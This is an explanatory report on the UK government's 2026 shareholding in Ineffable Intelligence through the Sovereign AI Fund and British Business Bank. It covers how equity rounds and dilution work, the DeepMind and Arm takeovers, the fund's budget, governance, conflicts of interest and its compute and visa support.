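# The UK government's investment in Ineffable Intelligence through Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank

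## The investment in outline, and the terms it uses

On 27 April 2026 the British government announced that two public investors, the Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank, were buying shares in Ineffable Intelligence. The London company wants to build AI systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. The two investors' money was a small part of a $1.1 billion funding round. Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed, led the round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion, Muvija M reported for Reuters that day. The government's press release, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, described Ineffable as "anchored in Britain" and said the money would help it develop its technology, hire staff and expand from the UK. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, presented the purchase as part of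 making the country an "AI maker" as well as an "AI taker". George Mills, an investment director at the British Business Bank, said the bank was backing strategically important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK".

### The organisations and people involved

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the ministry in charge of AI policy at the time of the investment. In July 2026 a new prime minister broke it up and moved responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

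The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit inside DSIT in 2025 to strengthen the country's own AI industry. Its chair is James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). The Sovereign AI Fund is the money, up to £500 million, that the unit invests and spends. Kendall launched the fund on 16 April 2026, eleven days before the Ineffable announcement. Official statements often use "Sovereign AI" for both the unit and the fund, and by November 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) used the name "Sovereign AI Venture Fund".

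The British Business Bank is a wholly government-owned development bank, founded in 2014, that helps smaller businesses obtain finance. It does not operate as a bank in the ordinary sense. It invested in Ineffable through a subsidiary, British Patient Capital.

Ineffable Intelligence became a legal entity in November 2025. Its founder, David Silver, became a director in January 2026 after leaving Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Silver is a professor at University College London. At DeepMind he led the work on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, and helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. Ineffable calls the system it hopes to build a "superlearner".

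### How a young company sells shares

A company with no sales or trading history will struggle to borrow, but it can raise cash by selling shares in itself. The portion of the company that a buyer's shares represent is the buyer's equity stake. Investors accept that they may lose all the money they put in. They hope to profit from dividends or, more often with young technology companies, from selling their shares at a higher price when another company buys the business or it joins a stock exchange.

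Companies usually raise this money in rounds. A seed round is the first large one, and it normally comes before there is a product to sell. The British Business Bank's *A guide to equity funding stages for your business* lists market research, prototypes and the first important hires as typical uses of seed money. Later rounds are named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on) and tend to be larger. Ineffable's round came at the seed stage but otherwise had little in common with a typical seed round. It raised well over the £0.42 billion that the guide gives as the total for all seed-stage fundraising in the first quarter of 2022.

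Suppose the founders of an invented company, Tern Ltd, own all of its 8 million shares. They agree with a group of investors on a pre-money valuation of £80 million, which is what the company is worth before the investment, or £10 a share. The investors then pay £20 million for 2 million new shares. The money goes to the company, not to the founders, so Tern is now worth £20 million more, and its post-money valuation is £100 million. The investors own 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%. An investor's stake is the amount they invest divided by the post-money valuation.

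People often quote a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money, and the difference can be large. If the £80 million had been Tern's post-money valuation, the same £20 million would have bought 25% of the company. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2024), gives a similar example in its glossary, where an investment of $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million buys 20% of a company if the valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

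Most large rounds have several investors. One or two lead the round by negotiating the price and the main terms with the founders. The rest co-invest, which means they buy shares in the same round, usually on the same terms. If a state fund supplies £1 million of Tern's £20 million, it receives 100,000 shares, or 1% of the company, at the price the lead investor negotiated. The Sovereign AI Fund presents itself to founders as a similar kind of investor. Its managers write of private venture firms, "We match their terms", in Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, before listing what else the state can offer.

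Two years later Tern needs more money. It has made good progress, and new investors value it at £200 million before their own contribution, or £20 a share. They put in £50 million and receive 2.5 million new shares, which raises the total from 10 million to 12.5 million. This dilutes the earlier holders, meaning that each now owns a smaller percentage of the company even though none of them has sold any shares.

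| Tern Ltd (invented) | Before the seed round | After the seed round | After the later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 8 million | 10 million | 12.5 million |
| Price per share | £10 | £10 | £20 |
| Value of the company | £80 million | £100 million | £250 million |
| Founders | 100% | 80% | 64% |
| All seed investors | none | 20%, worth £20 million | 16%, worth £40 million |
| State fund (one of the seed investors) | none | 1%, worth £1 million | 0.8%, worth £2 million |
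| Later investors | none | none | 20%, worth £50 million |

Dilution need not make anyone poorer. *Raising equity funding*, a guide for founders from Scottish Enterprise, Scotland's economic development agency, says that a smaller percentage should be worth more than the larger one was if the company has grown in value. The seed investors in Tern have doubled their money. If the company had disappointed investors, the new ones might have valued it at only £50 million, or £5 a share. Their £50 million would then have bought 10 million shares, leaving the seed investors with 10% of the company, worth half of what they paid.

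Dilution generally reduces an investor's influence, because votes usually follow the number of shares. An investor who wants to keep the same percentage has to buy that percentage of each new round, and some investors negotiate a right to do so. This would have cost the state fund £500,000 in Tern. In a £1 billion round, an investor with 1% would need £10 million to stay at 1%, and £10 million is the top of the range that the UK government gives for a typical investment by the Sovereign AI Fund.

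### What shareholders can decide

Shareholders own a company, but its directors manage it. *Model Articles of Association*, by qLegal, the legal advice clinic at Queen Mary University of London, explains that most start-ups in England and Wales are private companies limited by shares that adopt a standard set of rules. These rules, which ministers set in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, let the directors use all of the company's powers to manage the business. In practice, the directors therefore make most of the decisions that tie a company to a particular country, including where it opens offices and laboratories, whom it hires, where it rents computing power, and on what terms it licenses its inventions.

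Shareholders act by voting on resolutions. The *Companies Act 2006* gives each share one vote, on a written resolution or in a formal poll, unless the company's articles (its internal rulebook) provide otherwise. An ordinary resolution needs a simple majority and can appoint or remove a director. A special resolution needs a majority of at least 75% and is required to change the articles and, under the model articles, to order the directors to take or refrain from an action.

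After Tern's seed round, the founders' 80% is enough to pass either kind of resolution by themselves. After the later round, their 64% still lets them choose the board, but they can't pass a special resolution without other votes. The seed and later investors, with 36% between them, could combine to block one. A single holder needs more than 25% to block one alone. The UK government's *Choose your shareholders for companies limited by shares* uses the same threshold to define a "person with significant control". The state fund, at 0.8%, would affect the result only in an extremely close vote. If Tern's directors decided to move its research to California, the fund could object and try to persuade the larger shareholders to replace the board, but it could not stop the move with its own votes.

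Investors can bargain for rights beyond the ordinary vote, so a shareholder's percentage does not fully determine its influence. Venture capital firms commonly buy preference shares (called preferred stock in the US), whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold. The SEC lists other rights that may come with these shares, including the power to elect a particular director or approve major transactions. A shareholders' agreement, which is a private contract, can also list "reserved matters", steps the company may not take without the investors' consent. Such a clause could give the owner of 1% a veto over moving the headquarters or selling the patents. But the founders and lead investors would have to agree to it, and an investor offering a small sum has little to bargain with when others are offering more for the same shares.

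### How a shareholding differs from a grant, a loan or state ownership

Grants and loans are older ways for governments to support companies. With a grant, the state pays for a particular purpose, such as a research project, and receives no part of the company. It can attach conditions, including where the work takes place. With a loan, the company must repay the money with interest by an agreed date. The state ranks ahead of shareholders if the company fails, but gains nothing extra if the company's value rises. Shares have no repayment date. The state may lose its whole investment, but it benefits from any rise in the company's value in proportion to its stake.

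In a state-owned company, such as the British Business Bank, the government holds all or most of the votes and can choose the board. Ineffable is a private company, and two of its many shareholders are public bodies.

Owning shares also gives the state a financial interest that can conflict with its wish to keep a company in the UK. If a foreign technology group offered £500 million for Tern after its later round, the state fund's 0.8% would bring in £4 million, four times what it paid, but the buyer might then close Tern's British laboratory. A grant with a condition on location would have earned the taxpayer nothing, but it would have required Tern to keep the laboratory in Britain, at least for as long as the grant lasted.

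### Compute, AI sovereignty and keeping a company in Britain

Two more terms come from AI policy. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* describes compute as the processing power of the chips that developers use to train AI systems and answer users' requests. A common measure is the GPU hour, which is one hour's use of the specialised chip on which most AI runs. Sovereign AI offers start-ups up to a million GPU hours. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to make its own choices about the AI it depends on. Kendall acknowledged in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech on the day after the Ineffable announcement, that each nation interprets the idea in its own way.

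Ministers link buying shares to sovereignty through the idea of anchoring, which means keeping a company's headquarters, staff, research and ownership of its inventions in Britain as it grows. In the speech that opened the fund, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Kendall told founders that her mission was to make sure they "never have to choose between your ambition and your home". This is a promise to make staying attractive, but it places no duty on founders to stay, and a minority shareholder can enforce such a duty only if it is written into a contract. Ineffable's founder and largest investors will make most of the decisions about where the company does its work, and the public investors provided a small part of the money, which raises the question of what a small public shareholding can do to keep a company in the country.

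## From the sale of DeepMind to a national AI fund, 2014 to 2025

The British state's interest in owning shares in AI companies goes back to two foreign takeovers. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in January 2014. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm, the Cambridge company whose chip designs run most of the world's smartphones, in 2016. People who think Britain sells its best technology companies too early often cite the two together. Public investment might have changed what happened to DeepMind, a young company in need of money, but it would have made little difference to Arm, which was large, profitable and already on the stock market.

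### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to develop general-purpose learning programs. When Google bought the company in 2014, it declined to comment on the price, and reports at the time disagreed. Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) gave a price of $400 million, citing the technology site Re/code. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate, named Facebook as the rival bidder. People in Britain usually quote £400 million, or about $660 million at the exchange rate of the time, a figure from a Guardian headline that CBMM (2014), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed in its news that week.

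Politicians paid little attention to the sale. The government made no formal statement, and DeepMind came up only once that year in Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament (Davies, *A Lost Decade?*, 2024). The investor Ian Hogarth, who went on to chair the government's AI Safety Institute, later asked whether ministers should have blocked the sale or should even try to reverse it.

The sale changed very little for twelve years. Hassabis went on running DeepMind from London, and in time he took charge of Google's other AI work as well. A Bloomberg column, published in India by ThePrint as *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), put it this way: "Externally, DeepMind was a US takeover. Internally, it became a British one." This arrangement ended in August 2026, and nobody in Britain had a vote on the change. Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive, Google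 abolished the post, and control passed to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran who works in Mountain View, California. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the change to delayed models and a series of senior departures. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described two competing explanations of why Hassabis had stepped back.

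The profits passed to Google's shareholders when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $400 billion at the time and has gained roughly $4 trillion since. If DeepMind accounts for only 1% of Alphabet's present value, it is worth about $44 billion, more than 60 times the 2014 price. The Bloomberg columnist, who makes a similar calculation, admits that it is hard to say how much of the rise is due to DeepMind, and that without Google's money DeepMind might have struggled to keep its research going for so long.

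Britain lost ownership of DeepMind in the sale and, eventually, the power to decide where its leaders are based, but the laboratory stayed in the country for at least the first twelve years. The government's AI plan of January 2025 still listed DeepMind among the country's "local AI winners", and David Silver worked there until he left to found Ineffable.

It is also doubtful that a public shareholding would have kept DeepMind British. A state fund with 1% of the votes could not have stopped the sale. To prevent it, a British investor would have had to offer enough money for the founders to turn down both Google and Facebook, and then keep funding the company as computing costs rose. In 2014 the state had no fund for this, and no private British investor stepped in.

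### The sale of Arm and its New York listing

SoftBank paid £24.3 billion for Arm. Before the shareholders voted, BusinessDay reported that Lord Myners, a former minister for the City of London, had called the sale an example of Britain "selling out of our winners", while Eileen Burbidge, a Treasury adviser, thought it a "great deal". SoftBank promised to employ more people in Cambridge. The Bloomberg columnist called that pledge novel but added that such commitments usually expire or leave the buyer room for interpretation.

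Four years later SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to the American chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was open to working with the British government to expand Arm's research in the country. Fortune (2020) reported that Hermann Hauser, one of Arm's founders, still feared Nvidia would move Arm's headquarters to the United States and ruin its business, which depends on licensing designs to chipmakers that compete with one another. Nvidia gave up the purchase in 2022 after regulators in several countries objected, and in 2023 SoftBank listed Arm's shares in New York instead of London.

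In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, told the BBC that he would have blocked the 2016 sale of Arm. He said Arm could have been the largest company on the London Stock Exchange and "40% of the way" to the trillion-dollar company he thinks the country needs (Jack, *I'd have vetoed foreign sale of UK tech giant, says Business Secretary*). His view assumes Arm would have grown as much under its old owners, which nobody can check.

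Arm is a poor argument for a fund that buys small stakes in start-ups. The company had not run out of money when its shareholders accepted a cash offer, and a public investor with a few per cent of the shares could only have voted against the sale. A legal power to stop the takeover might have kept Arm in British hands, but in 2016 ministers could intervene in mergers only on a few narrow grounds, such as national security and media plurality. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gave them wider powers to examine and block deals. The New York listing was a separate problem, because it depended on where investors would pay most for the shares.

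Arm also continued its work in Britain after its ownership moved abroad, and kept its headquarters in Cambridge. At a meeting in July 2025, academics, officials and business people still counted it among Britain's strengths in AI hardware, according to *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme.

### Is there a shortage of British finance?

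The figures from 2025 and 2026 support only part of the usual explanation for such sales, which is that a British company can find money to start but not to grow. According to this explanation, a company that needs hundreds of millions of pounds turns to American investors or sells itself to a company that has it.

The leading UK AI companies had raised over £20 billion of private capital and were together worth more than £45 billion, according to an index by the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, cited in City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). Kendall said in June 2026 that Britain had received almost half of all venture capital invested in Europe that year, its highest share for 16 years (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*).

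A third of AI start-up leaders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the UK, citing a lack of capital and talent, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because considering a move doesn't commit a founder to moving, and the finding doesn't separate the lack of capital from the lack of talent. According to the ai@cam brief, British venture capital and private equity are substantial but operate on a smaller scale than in the US and China, which makes it harder for companies to raise billions of dollars at a time. The brief gives no figure for the difference.

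Distinguishing where money is invested from where it comes from makes these findings easier to reconcile. Kendall's figure counts all money invested in Britain, whoever owns it, and compares Britain with the rest of Europe, not with the United States. By that measure, Ineffable's $1.1 billion round was a major success for British fundraising, but American firms led it. The company raised enough money, but there were too few British investors able to provide most of it.

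Foreign investment can make a company more likely to move abroad later. Venture capital funds eventually have to sell their shares, and they often get the highest price from an American company or on the American stock market. The Bloomberg columnist describes how a company with its main listing in New York may then move its headquarters and senior staff to the US, partly because this may help it join the S&P 500, the index that many American funds track. The columnist proposes getting British institutions and savers to invest more at home, which would take much longer than setting up a public fund.

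### January 2025: the call for national champions

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, the Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for AI. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations, most of them about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The last was to "Create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI", which would work with private companies, with a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems.

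Clifford reasoned that countries which only buy AI will have little influence over how it works or who profits from it. "We need companies at the frontier that will be our UK national champions", he wrote. A national champion is a company that a government backs because it expects the company's success to benefit the whole country. Clifford did not think private investors would fund a new British challenger on their own, especially in the next two or three years, because the leading companies were too far ahead. He therefore wanted the state to be more active, and cited Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as models.

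MITI steered credit and foreign technology towards Japanese companies and kept foreign owners out of many industries, while Singapore's board mainly persuaded foreign manufacturers to build factories there. Clifford's unit was to do some of each. It could help found companies, join their funding rounds and form joint ventures, but it could also make deals with companies already at the frontier, nearly all of them American. A "stake" in frontier AI could therefore mean either owning shares in a British company or hosting a large London office of a foreign laboratory.

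The unit would invest directly in companies and help them find sites for data centres, use valuable public data, recruit from abroad and work with the security services. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies governed the technology. Clifford did not explain how much money the unit should have or how it would secure that influence.

Ministers accepted the recommendation. The official response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) promised a new team to support national champions with data centre sites, data, help with recruitment and introductions to the security services, but it omitted direct investment, the first item on Clifford's list. Kyle, technology secretary at the time, told the UK Parliament that the team would work with the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce, the small group that bought Covid-19 vaccines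 for Britain in 2020. He also mentioned compute, data and talent, but not capital.

### June 2025: money for the unit and the bank

Five months later, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025*, which set departments' budgets for the following years, allotted about £2 billion to AI. Up to a quarter of this was for the new unit, which was to work with the British Business Bank "to support the emergence of national AI champions". The bank separately received a much larger sum for businesses of every kind.

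| Spending Review, June 2025 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | about £2 billion | carrying out Clifford's plan |
| Sovereign AI Unit | up to £500 million | supporting national AI champions |
| AI Security Institute | £240 million | research on the most advanced AI |
| British Business Bank, new capital | £2.9 billion | helping companies start and grow |
| British Business Bank, total capacity | £25.6 billion | loans, share purchases and guarantees |

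The £25.6 billion includes £8 billion of guarantees, which are promises to cover lenders' losses, and the bank will fund part of the rest from returns on its past investments, so not all of it is new money. The Treasury expected the increase to raise the bank's investments to around £2.5 billion a year. Ineffable's funding round, at roughly £800 million, was about a third of that and more than the Sovereign AI Unit's entire budget for several years, so neither body could lead many rounds of that size.

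A change in the government's borrowing rules made the bank's expansion possible. Since the autumn 2024 Budget, the main debt target has been based on what the state owes minus its financial assets, including shares and loans. If the Treasury borrows £100 million to buy shares worth that amount, the measure does not rise unless the shares lose value, whereas borrowing £100 million for a grant raises it by the full amount. This gave ministers a reason unrelated to AI to buy shares rather than give grants, although it did not reduce the risk of the investments failing.

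The whole budget of the technology department, DSIT, most of it for research, was to grow by 0.9% a year after inflation over the spending review period. Some coverage overstated the increase. Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review* quoted Mark Ferguson, a policy specialist at the law firm, who called DSIT arguably the biggest winner, with average growth of 7.4% a year. In the Treasury's tables, that rate applies only to day-to-day spending, which was less than £1 billion a year.

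Later in June the government published its Industrial Strategy, a plan for directing public support to eight sectors it considered to have the best prospects of growth, ranging from manufacturing and clean energy to finance, defence and the arts. AI belongs to the digital and technologies sector, and the strategy also treats it as a way of raising productivity in all eight. This gave AI a secure place in economic policy, but the eight sectors cover a large part of the economy, whereas Clifford had asked the new unit for "concentrated bets" on a few areas of research. The emphasis on sovereignty grew afterwards, and by June 2026 the first annual update to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), the part of the strategy that deals with technology companies, noted a "growing focus on strategic and sovereign capabilities".

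### November 2025: a chair and a Budget

On 20 November 2025 ministers named James Wise as chair of the Sovereign AI Unit in the announcement *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. Wise described "a new type of government fund" that would be the first choice for founders building essential parts of Britain's AI industry and would make "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer". Buying shares had been a minor part of the government's plans, but it became central with a venture capitalist in charge. Wise mentioned profit but not the influence over frontier AI that Clifford had also wanted.

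The same announcement included up to £100 million for an advance market commitment, in which the government promises, before a product exists, to buy it if it meets an agreed standard. The commitment was for AI chips from British start-ups, and would make the government their first customer rather than a shareholder.

The Budget on 26 November directed the British Business Bank to aim 60% of its venture and growth investment at scale-ups, companies past the start-up stage that need money to expand. The UK government's *Budget backs technology firms to start-up, scale-up and stay in Britain* added that the bank would help draw more pension savings into British companies and back at least five new funds for Series B rounds, the stage at which finance is supposed to be short. Ineffable, with its huge seed round, does not fit neatly into the scheme.

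Another measure was more relevant to the problem of Arm. For three years, buyers of shares in newly listed UK companies would be exempt from stamp duty, which is normally 0.5% of the price. In her speech at Bloomberg, Kendall called this "a compelling reason to stay in the UK". The exemption would make shares in London slightly cheaper to buy, but a 0.5% saving gives a founder little reason to stay if they expect New York investors to value the company at 20% more.

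By the end of 2025 the unit had a budget, a chair and some early projects, including an £8 million collaboration to produce data for drug discovery. In January 2026 the one-year progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as met. It listed putting the unit to work as a task for the year ahead. The fund opened to founders in April.

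### The case for customers as well as capital

The ai@cam brief, also from November 2025, concluded that the government's approach was "not yet" enough to give Britain real choices about AI. The brief drew on the July meeting, so it rests on informed judgement rather than measurement, but it identifies the plan's weak point. Ministers were paying for research, computing power and young companies, while hospitals and government departments went on buying AI from large foreign suppliers. A British start-up could get public money to build a product and then find that no public body would buy it. It would have to look for customers abroad, and might move there or sell itself to a foreign owner. The brief cites Tract, an AI company that closed after two years and whose founders blamed a British market that was "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change".

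The brief therefore recommended that the government act as an anchor customer, a large and dependable early buyer, and consider in each purchase whether the money would build up British suppliers or deepen reliance on foreign ones. It called for competition policy to stop dominant companies from locking customers in, and for support for open-source AI, which British companies can use and adapt without depending on one supplier. It also criticised the government's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other foreign companies, which were not binding and gave Britain access to technology without necessarily teaching anyone there to build it. It said future agreements should require joint development and knowledge transfer. It also recommended making someone in government responsible for coordinating these policies, since the unit, the AI Security Institute and the departments that buy software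 had separate aims.

The brief says little about the drawbacks of buying British. If the foreign product is better or cheaper, patients get a worse product or taxpayers pay more, and a company with guaranteed customers has less reason to improve. The advice also suits companies that need buyers, such as Tract, which a public contract might have saved. It is less suited to a company like DeepMind in 2014, which needed years of funding for research with no certain product, or Ineffable, which was in much the same position when it sought investors.

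## How the two public investors worked by April 2026

Liz Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund on the evening of 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a British company that makes software for self-driving cars. In her speech, Kendall said the fund had already made two direct investments. One was in Callosum, a London start-up whose software lets different kinds of computer chip work together. The other, which she did not name, was in Ineffable.

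James Wise, the fund's chair, used the launch to answer critics who expected a government fund to be slow. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, he described meeting a company's founders on Monday, doing due diligence (the checks made before investing) on Tuesday, deciding on Wednesday and taking the founders out to celebrate on Thursday. Speed matters because popular start-ups can fill a funding round in days. But one day of checks is enough only if the fund's staff already know the field well or can rely on other investors' work.

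The British Business Bank is older and far larger than Sovereign AI, and in April 2026 it belonged to a different ministry, the Department for Business and Trade. Wise said that founders who later needed bigger sums would have "a hotline to the British Business Bank". In the sequence he described, the fund buys shares early and the bank helps with later rounds. Ineffable's seed round was so large that both bought shares in it.

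### What the £500 million pays for

Only part of the fund's money is for buying shares. Kanishka Narayan, then the AI minister, told Parliament in June that a total of "around £500 million" supported equity investment, computing time, research funding and routes to government contracts (Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*). The launch press release, the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, put the research and development offer at £282 million. If that comes out of the £500 million, no more than £218 million remains for shares and everything else.

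Boardwave (2026), a network for European technology founders, gave its members a different account. It placed the £282 million alongside the £500 million and estimated that the fund could back about 25 companies at £20 million each. Narayan's wording fits better with a single pot, as does the 2025 Spending Review, which gave the whole unit up to £500 million. On that reading, the fund could make between 22 and 44 investments of £5 million to £10 million, but only if it spent nothing on contracts and kept nothing back for its companies' later rounds. The total has also changed since the launch. Williamson (2026), in *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain’s Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit*, gave it as £640 million in December.

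Published figures for the size of a single investment also differ. When it announced the Ineffable investment, the UK government said that £1 million to £10 million was typical, though every company's circumstances would be different. Tech.eu reported investments of £5 million to £10 million, while Boardwave described a cap of £20 million. Sovereign AI's website lists a range of £1 million to £10 million in its text, but £1 million to £20 million in the short description it supplies to search engines. These figures are compatible if £10 million is the usual upper limit and £20 million is the most the fund will invest in exceptional cases, and both amounts are small compared with Ineffable's $1.1 billion round.

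The fund looks for companies in five fields: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and the testing and assurance of AI systems. Wise said at the launch that it would back companies "we believe are national priorities and on commercial terms", and that each must have the potential to be a huge commercial success. A company making a tool that only the armed forces need could be a national priority without having that potential, and a government contract would suit it better than an investment.

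Most venture investments lose money or return little, and funds rely on a few large successes to make up for the rest. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* quoted a defender of the fund, Gaffney, who accepted that some of its companies would fail but was confident in the fund overall because AI was growing so quickly. But if investors all expect that growth, they will pay high prices for shares, and even a successful company may then be a poor investment.

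### Who makes the decisions

The fund buys shares through British Technology Investments, a company the government set up before the Sovereign AI Unit existed. Companies House's *BRITISH TECHNOLOGY INVESTMENTS LIMITED* records that it dates from September 2019 and is limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. It already invested in advanced technology through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, according to the UK government's *British Technology Investments Ltd*. Using this company meant DSIT did not have to create a new one before the fund could invest.

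Narayan explained the division of powers in a written answer to Parliament on 22 May 2026. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and the amount of risk it may take. The board of British Technology Investments delegates individual decisions, up to a set limit, to an investment committee chaired by the fund's managing partner. The committee reports each month to that board and to a separate strategy board, which oversees the whole programme. In a second answer that day, Narayan said the British Technology Investments board might decide "exceptional cases" itself. He did not give the committee's limit or define an exceptional case, but an unusually large investment would probably qualify.

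Both answers describe the arrangements in the future tense, and the managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, took up the post only in May, so the answers do not show who chaired the committee when it approved Callosum and Ineffable. Kendall said at the launch that the committee was making its own decisions "free from political interference". Joséphine Kant, a former investor at the American start-up programme Y Combinator, was already head of ventures, and other staff came from the AI Security Institute.

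Independence from ministers reduces the risk that they will direct money to a favoured company or a marginal constituency. It also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad investment. Ministers answer to Parliament for the fund as a whole, but they can truthfully say they did not choose the companies.

Narayan said the department would judge value for money by how well the fund helped important AI companies grow, anchored them in the UK, attracted private capital and strengthened the wider industry. He did not say which aim would come first if anchoring a company meant giving up a profitable sale to a foreign buyer.

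### Conflicts of interest

Wise remained a partner at Balderton when he became chair, ITPro reported. Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, gave Parliament a list of ministerial appointments that describes his public post as "Sovereign AI Champion", for ten days a year from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026. An MP later asked what part the fund's chair would have in approving individual investments. Narayan's answer described the committee and the company's board but did not mention the chair.

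Balderton and the fund both invest in young British technology companies, which creates several possible conflicts of interest. A company that Balderton already partly owns might ask the fund for money. Balderton might want to invest in a company after Wise has learned about its finances through the fund. It might also buy shares in a company whose value has risen with public help. The usual remedy is recusal, where the person with the interest takes no part in the decision. Recusal deals well with the first case, but people who recuse themselves still know any confidential information they have learned.

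The same investors often meet, and Wayve is one example. Balderton co-led the company's February 2026 funding round with two other investors, and the British Business Bank also bought shares in it. Two months later, Wayve hosted the launch of the Sovereign AI Fund, although it had not named the fund among its investors. None of this is evidence of improper influence. Britain has few people with long experience of investing in AI companies, and most of them work for firms that own shares in such companies. If the fund excluded them all, its staff would have to learn AI investing while spending public money.

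DSIT's rules required its appointees to declare private interests, including those of close family members, that might conflict with their public duties (DSIT (2024)). The department had faced possible conflicts of interest with Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Safety Institute while he was a partner at the venture firm Plural. The government published a declaration listing his company directorships and the measures he had agreed with the department's most senior civil servant. Such declarations let outsiders compare a person's interests with the decisions of the body that person leads.

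Ashman came to the fund from LocalGlobe and Latitude, two venture funds under the same management. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) said that she would take no part in decisions involving her personal or financial interests. Details of those interests became public only in December 2026, when Williamson reported on documents that the government had attached to an email by mistake. They showed that Ashman was entitled to carried interest, a share of the profits that a fund pays its managers, from 17 investment vehicles. Three of these held stakes in CuspAI or Olix, two start-ups that the Sovereign AI Fund had also backed. Ashman had personally invested in a third start-up backed by the fund.

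The documents show that Ashman had told the department about these interests, and owning them does not mean she took part in the fund's decisions on the three companies. But she could profit if public money made the companies more valuable, even if her colleagues made every decision without her. Until the leak, outsiders had no list they could use to check that the recusals covered the right companies.

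### Computing time and other help

The fund offers several kinds of help that a private venture firm cannot. The terms below come from the government, Sovereign AI and Boardwave. Some date from the launch and others from later in 2026.

| Form of support | What a company can receive | What it gives or accepts in return |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | usually £1 million to £10 million | shares, on market terms |
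| Computing time | up to 1 million GPU hours | in some cases, a right of first refusal on later investment |
| Visas | a decision within one working day, with the first ten free | the recruits must work in research and development in the UK |
| Data and laboratories | research funding, starting with a £9 million call for datasets | other companies must be able to use what it builds |
| Government contracts | up to £5 million over one to two years | a product or service that the government may use |

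A million GPU hours is enough to run about 114 GPUs continuously for a year. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, the time is on Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine that the university built and runs for the government as part of the AI Research Resource.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so a full allocation is about 2% of the machine for a year. Six companies with full allocations would use about 13% of its annual capacity. At the launch, the fund was talking to around 30 more. If all 36 received the maximum, they would use three quarters of a machine that university researchers also need, so most awards will have to be smaller or the country will need more computers.

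These hours are enough to train a specialised model but not one of the largest general ones. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours to train its V3 model, and Meta reported using about 31 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Both used chips of the same generation as those in Isambard-AI. If a GPU hour costs £2 on the open market, a full allocation is worth £2 million, about as much as one of the fund's smaller investments. The founders give up no shares for it, so it costs them less than selling equity to pay for the same computing.

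The visa offer helps companies hire researchers from abroad. This can cost several thousand pounds in fees and involve a long wait, during which a larger company may make the researcher a better offer. At the launch, the government promised quick decisions and ten free visas to every company the fund invested in. The later scheme in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* repays application fees, the immigration health surcharge and the charge employers pay to sponsor skilled workers. Companies that receive other kinds of support, such as computing time, can also apply.

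Kendall also said the fund would pay the legal fees of start-ups that replace a foreign parent company with a British one, which founders call a "flip". Some British founders set up a parent company in Delaware because American investors know its law well. Paying the fees removes a small obstacle to moving the legal home of the business to Britain, but it does not prevent the company from moving it back.

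The money for data and laboratories pays for things that many companies could use but none has enough reason to build alone, such as a large set of biological measurements or a robot-run laboratory. Companies can build them with universities or leave the work to others. Others must be able to use the results, which makes the funding less valuable to a single company but more useful to the industry. The dataset will also still be in Britain if one of its users leaves.

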